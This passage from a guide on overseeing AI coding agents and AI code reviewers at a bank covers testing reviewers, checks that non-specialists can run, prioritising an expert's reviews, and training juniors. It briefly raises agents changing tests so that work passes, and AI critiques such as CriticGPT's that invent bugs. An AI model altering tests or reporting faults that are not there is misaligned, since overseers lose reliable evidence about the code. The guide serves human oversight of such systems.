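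AI reviewers also need to know the organisation's own rules. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook mistakes in a set of Python functions, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Another set broke industry-specific conventions, for instance by charging an insurance premium on a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. In a test with four models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. The experiments were small, but they suggest that an AI reviewer needs the bank's written rules as much as the coding agent does.

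Before relying on an AI reviewer, a team should test it on about 50 faulty changes and their corrected versions, and count the faults it misses and the correct code it rejects. Real mistakes make a better test than planted ones, which can be easier to catch. On the same 42 Verilog designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones.

### What a non-specialist can judge

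In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested a change accountable if AI agents wrote and reviewed it and software merged it automatically. At a bank, that person may know the accounts well but be unable to read COBOL.

Non-specialists can judge outputs, but they should write down the right answer before seeing the program's. A clerk who calculates the interest on $10,000 as $41.66 will notice if the program gives $41.67, but a clerk who is only asked whether $41.67 looks right may say yes. When the team uses cases to confirm business rules, it should likewise ask people what should happen in each case before showing them the draft rule, because Kaufman and colleagues found that people often accept plausible but wrong statements.

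A non-specialist can also examine the test evidence by asking:

- Where did the expected results come from?
- Which lines did no test run?
- Which kinds of planted fault did the checks miss?
- Did the agent change any tests?

The answers should come from the testing software or from another person, not from the agent that wrote the code.

Another option is to have a model translate the code into a language the reviewer knows. Suppose the agent has written this line of COBOL:

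`COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE / 240`

As before, $10,000 earns $41.66. A model might translate the line into Python as

`interest = round(balance / 240, 2)`

which gives $41.67. Someone reading the Python would conclude that the program rounds to the nearest cent. The team should therefore run the translation and the original on the same inputs before anyone relies on the translation. It is also safer to use a different model for the translation than for the code, and not to tell it what the code should do, because it might then translate the intention instead of the mistake. Whether such translations help people find faults is apparently untested.

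There is some evidence that AI critiques can help people who are worse than the AI at finding bugs. In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments, the model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also invented some. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. Other contractors preferred their reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. But the contractors using CriticGPT could read the code, so they could reject some of the invented bugs. Someone who can't read COBOL would need another way to test a critique. They can ask the AI reviewer for an input that makes the program fail, run the program on it, and compare the result with an answer they worked out themselves.

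### Spending the expert's hours

The expert should start with the work that affects the most code:

1. **The plan and the interfaces.** Before the agent writes much, the expert reads its plan and the formats in which the parts of the program will exchange data. If a field is one digit too short, every program that uses it may be wrong. The researchers in the NICAM port approved the agent's plan in this way.
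2. **The specification.** The expert settles the questions that the users couldn't answer and looks for missing rules. Each answer can prevent mistakes in many later changes.
3. **Changes that the checks couldn't reach.** These include code that no test runs, types of fault that the checks are known to miss, and changes on which the AI reviewers disagree.
4. **A random sample of everything else.** This shows whether the changes that seem safe really are.

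The third step depends on knowing which changes are risky, and 68% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know this. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review any change to payments, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces. Yang, He and colleagues also found that AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes, in changes that mix file types and in bug fixes. The team can ask the agent to split large changes into smaller ones.

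Suppose that ten of the week's 40 changes each have a 30% chance of a fault, because the tests don't cover them well, and the other 30 each have a 6% chance. On average, 3 of the risky changes and 1.8 of the others are faulty, which is 12% of all 40. An expert who can read ten changes will see an average of 3 faulty ones by choosing the risky ten, but only 1.2 by choosing at random.

An expert can review a faulty change and still miss the fault, so the table assumes that the expert notices half of the faults in the changes they review, in line with the result of Tufano and colleagues. The last row also assumes that the expert gives up two of the ten reviews to clarify a rule before the agent starts, and that this halves the fault rate in the risky changes.

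| How the expert spends the week | Faulty changes seen | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ten changes at random | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| The ten riskiest changes | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Eight risky changes and two of the others at random | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Clarifying a rule, then eight risky changes | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Clarifying the rule gives the best result because the agent makes fewer mistakes, even though the expert sees fewer faulty changes. The benefit continues into later weeks without taking more of the expert's time.

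Without the random sample, the team would never learn whether the "safe" changes really have a 6% fault rate, though reviewing it lets slightly more faults through. At two a week, the expert reads 24 of these changes in 12 weeks. One or two should be faulty if the rate is 6%, and about seven if it is 30%. If none are, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 12%, provided the expert would have noticed any fault. If the expert notices only half of the faults, that limit rises to about 24%, so it is worth reviewing the sampled changes more slowly and thoroughly than the rest.

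The expert should read a change before seeing any AI review of it, and should not read too many changes in one sitting. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb says in LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. Whenever the expert finds a fault, the team should add a test or written rule for it so nobody has to look for the same mistake again.

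### Training the next experts

Programmers also learn from code review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites research by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that passing on knowledge was as important an outcome of review as finding defects. When a senior colleague objects to a change that removes the bank's exemption for suspended accounts, a junior programmer learns why the exemption exists. If one AI agent writes the change and another approves it, the junior programmer never hears the objection.

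LeadDev argues that developers who only write prompts and inspect the results gradually lose the judgement they need to catch an AI's mistakes. Fong-Jones also worries about code that neither its author nor its reviewer understands. These are the concerns of experienced people rather than measured effects. AI can also help people learn. The same article describes how the developer Sam Aaron used AI models to explore an unfamiliar music program and then designed the new version himself. But Aaron credits his many years of experience, which a junior developer doesn't have.

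The loss is more serious for rare languages because a bank can't easily hire a replacement. It may also go unnoticed for years, since the remaining expert can answer every question until they retire.

The random sample is a good way to train juniors. A junior can review the two changes first and write down what seems wrong. The expert can then review them independently and discuss the differences with the junior. At two changes a week, the junior will review about 100 in a year. The team can also track how many of the faults found by the expert were missed by the junior, and use this to judge when the junior is ready to review risky changes alone. Most sampled changes will be correct, so the team should add some with known faults.

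Juniors also need to write some code themselves. The team could reserve a few small changes for them each month and use the agent only to review the result. Honeycomb has several engineers guide an agent together in real time, so more than one person understands the code from the start. At a bank, the COBOL expert and a junior could do this for the riskiest changes, with the junior instructing the agent and the expert asking the junior to explain each instruction.
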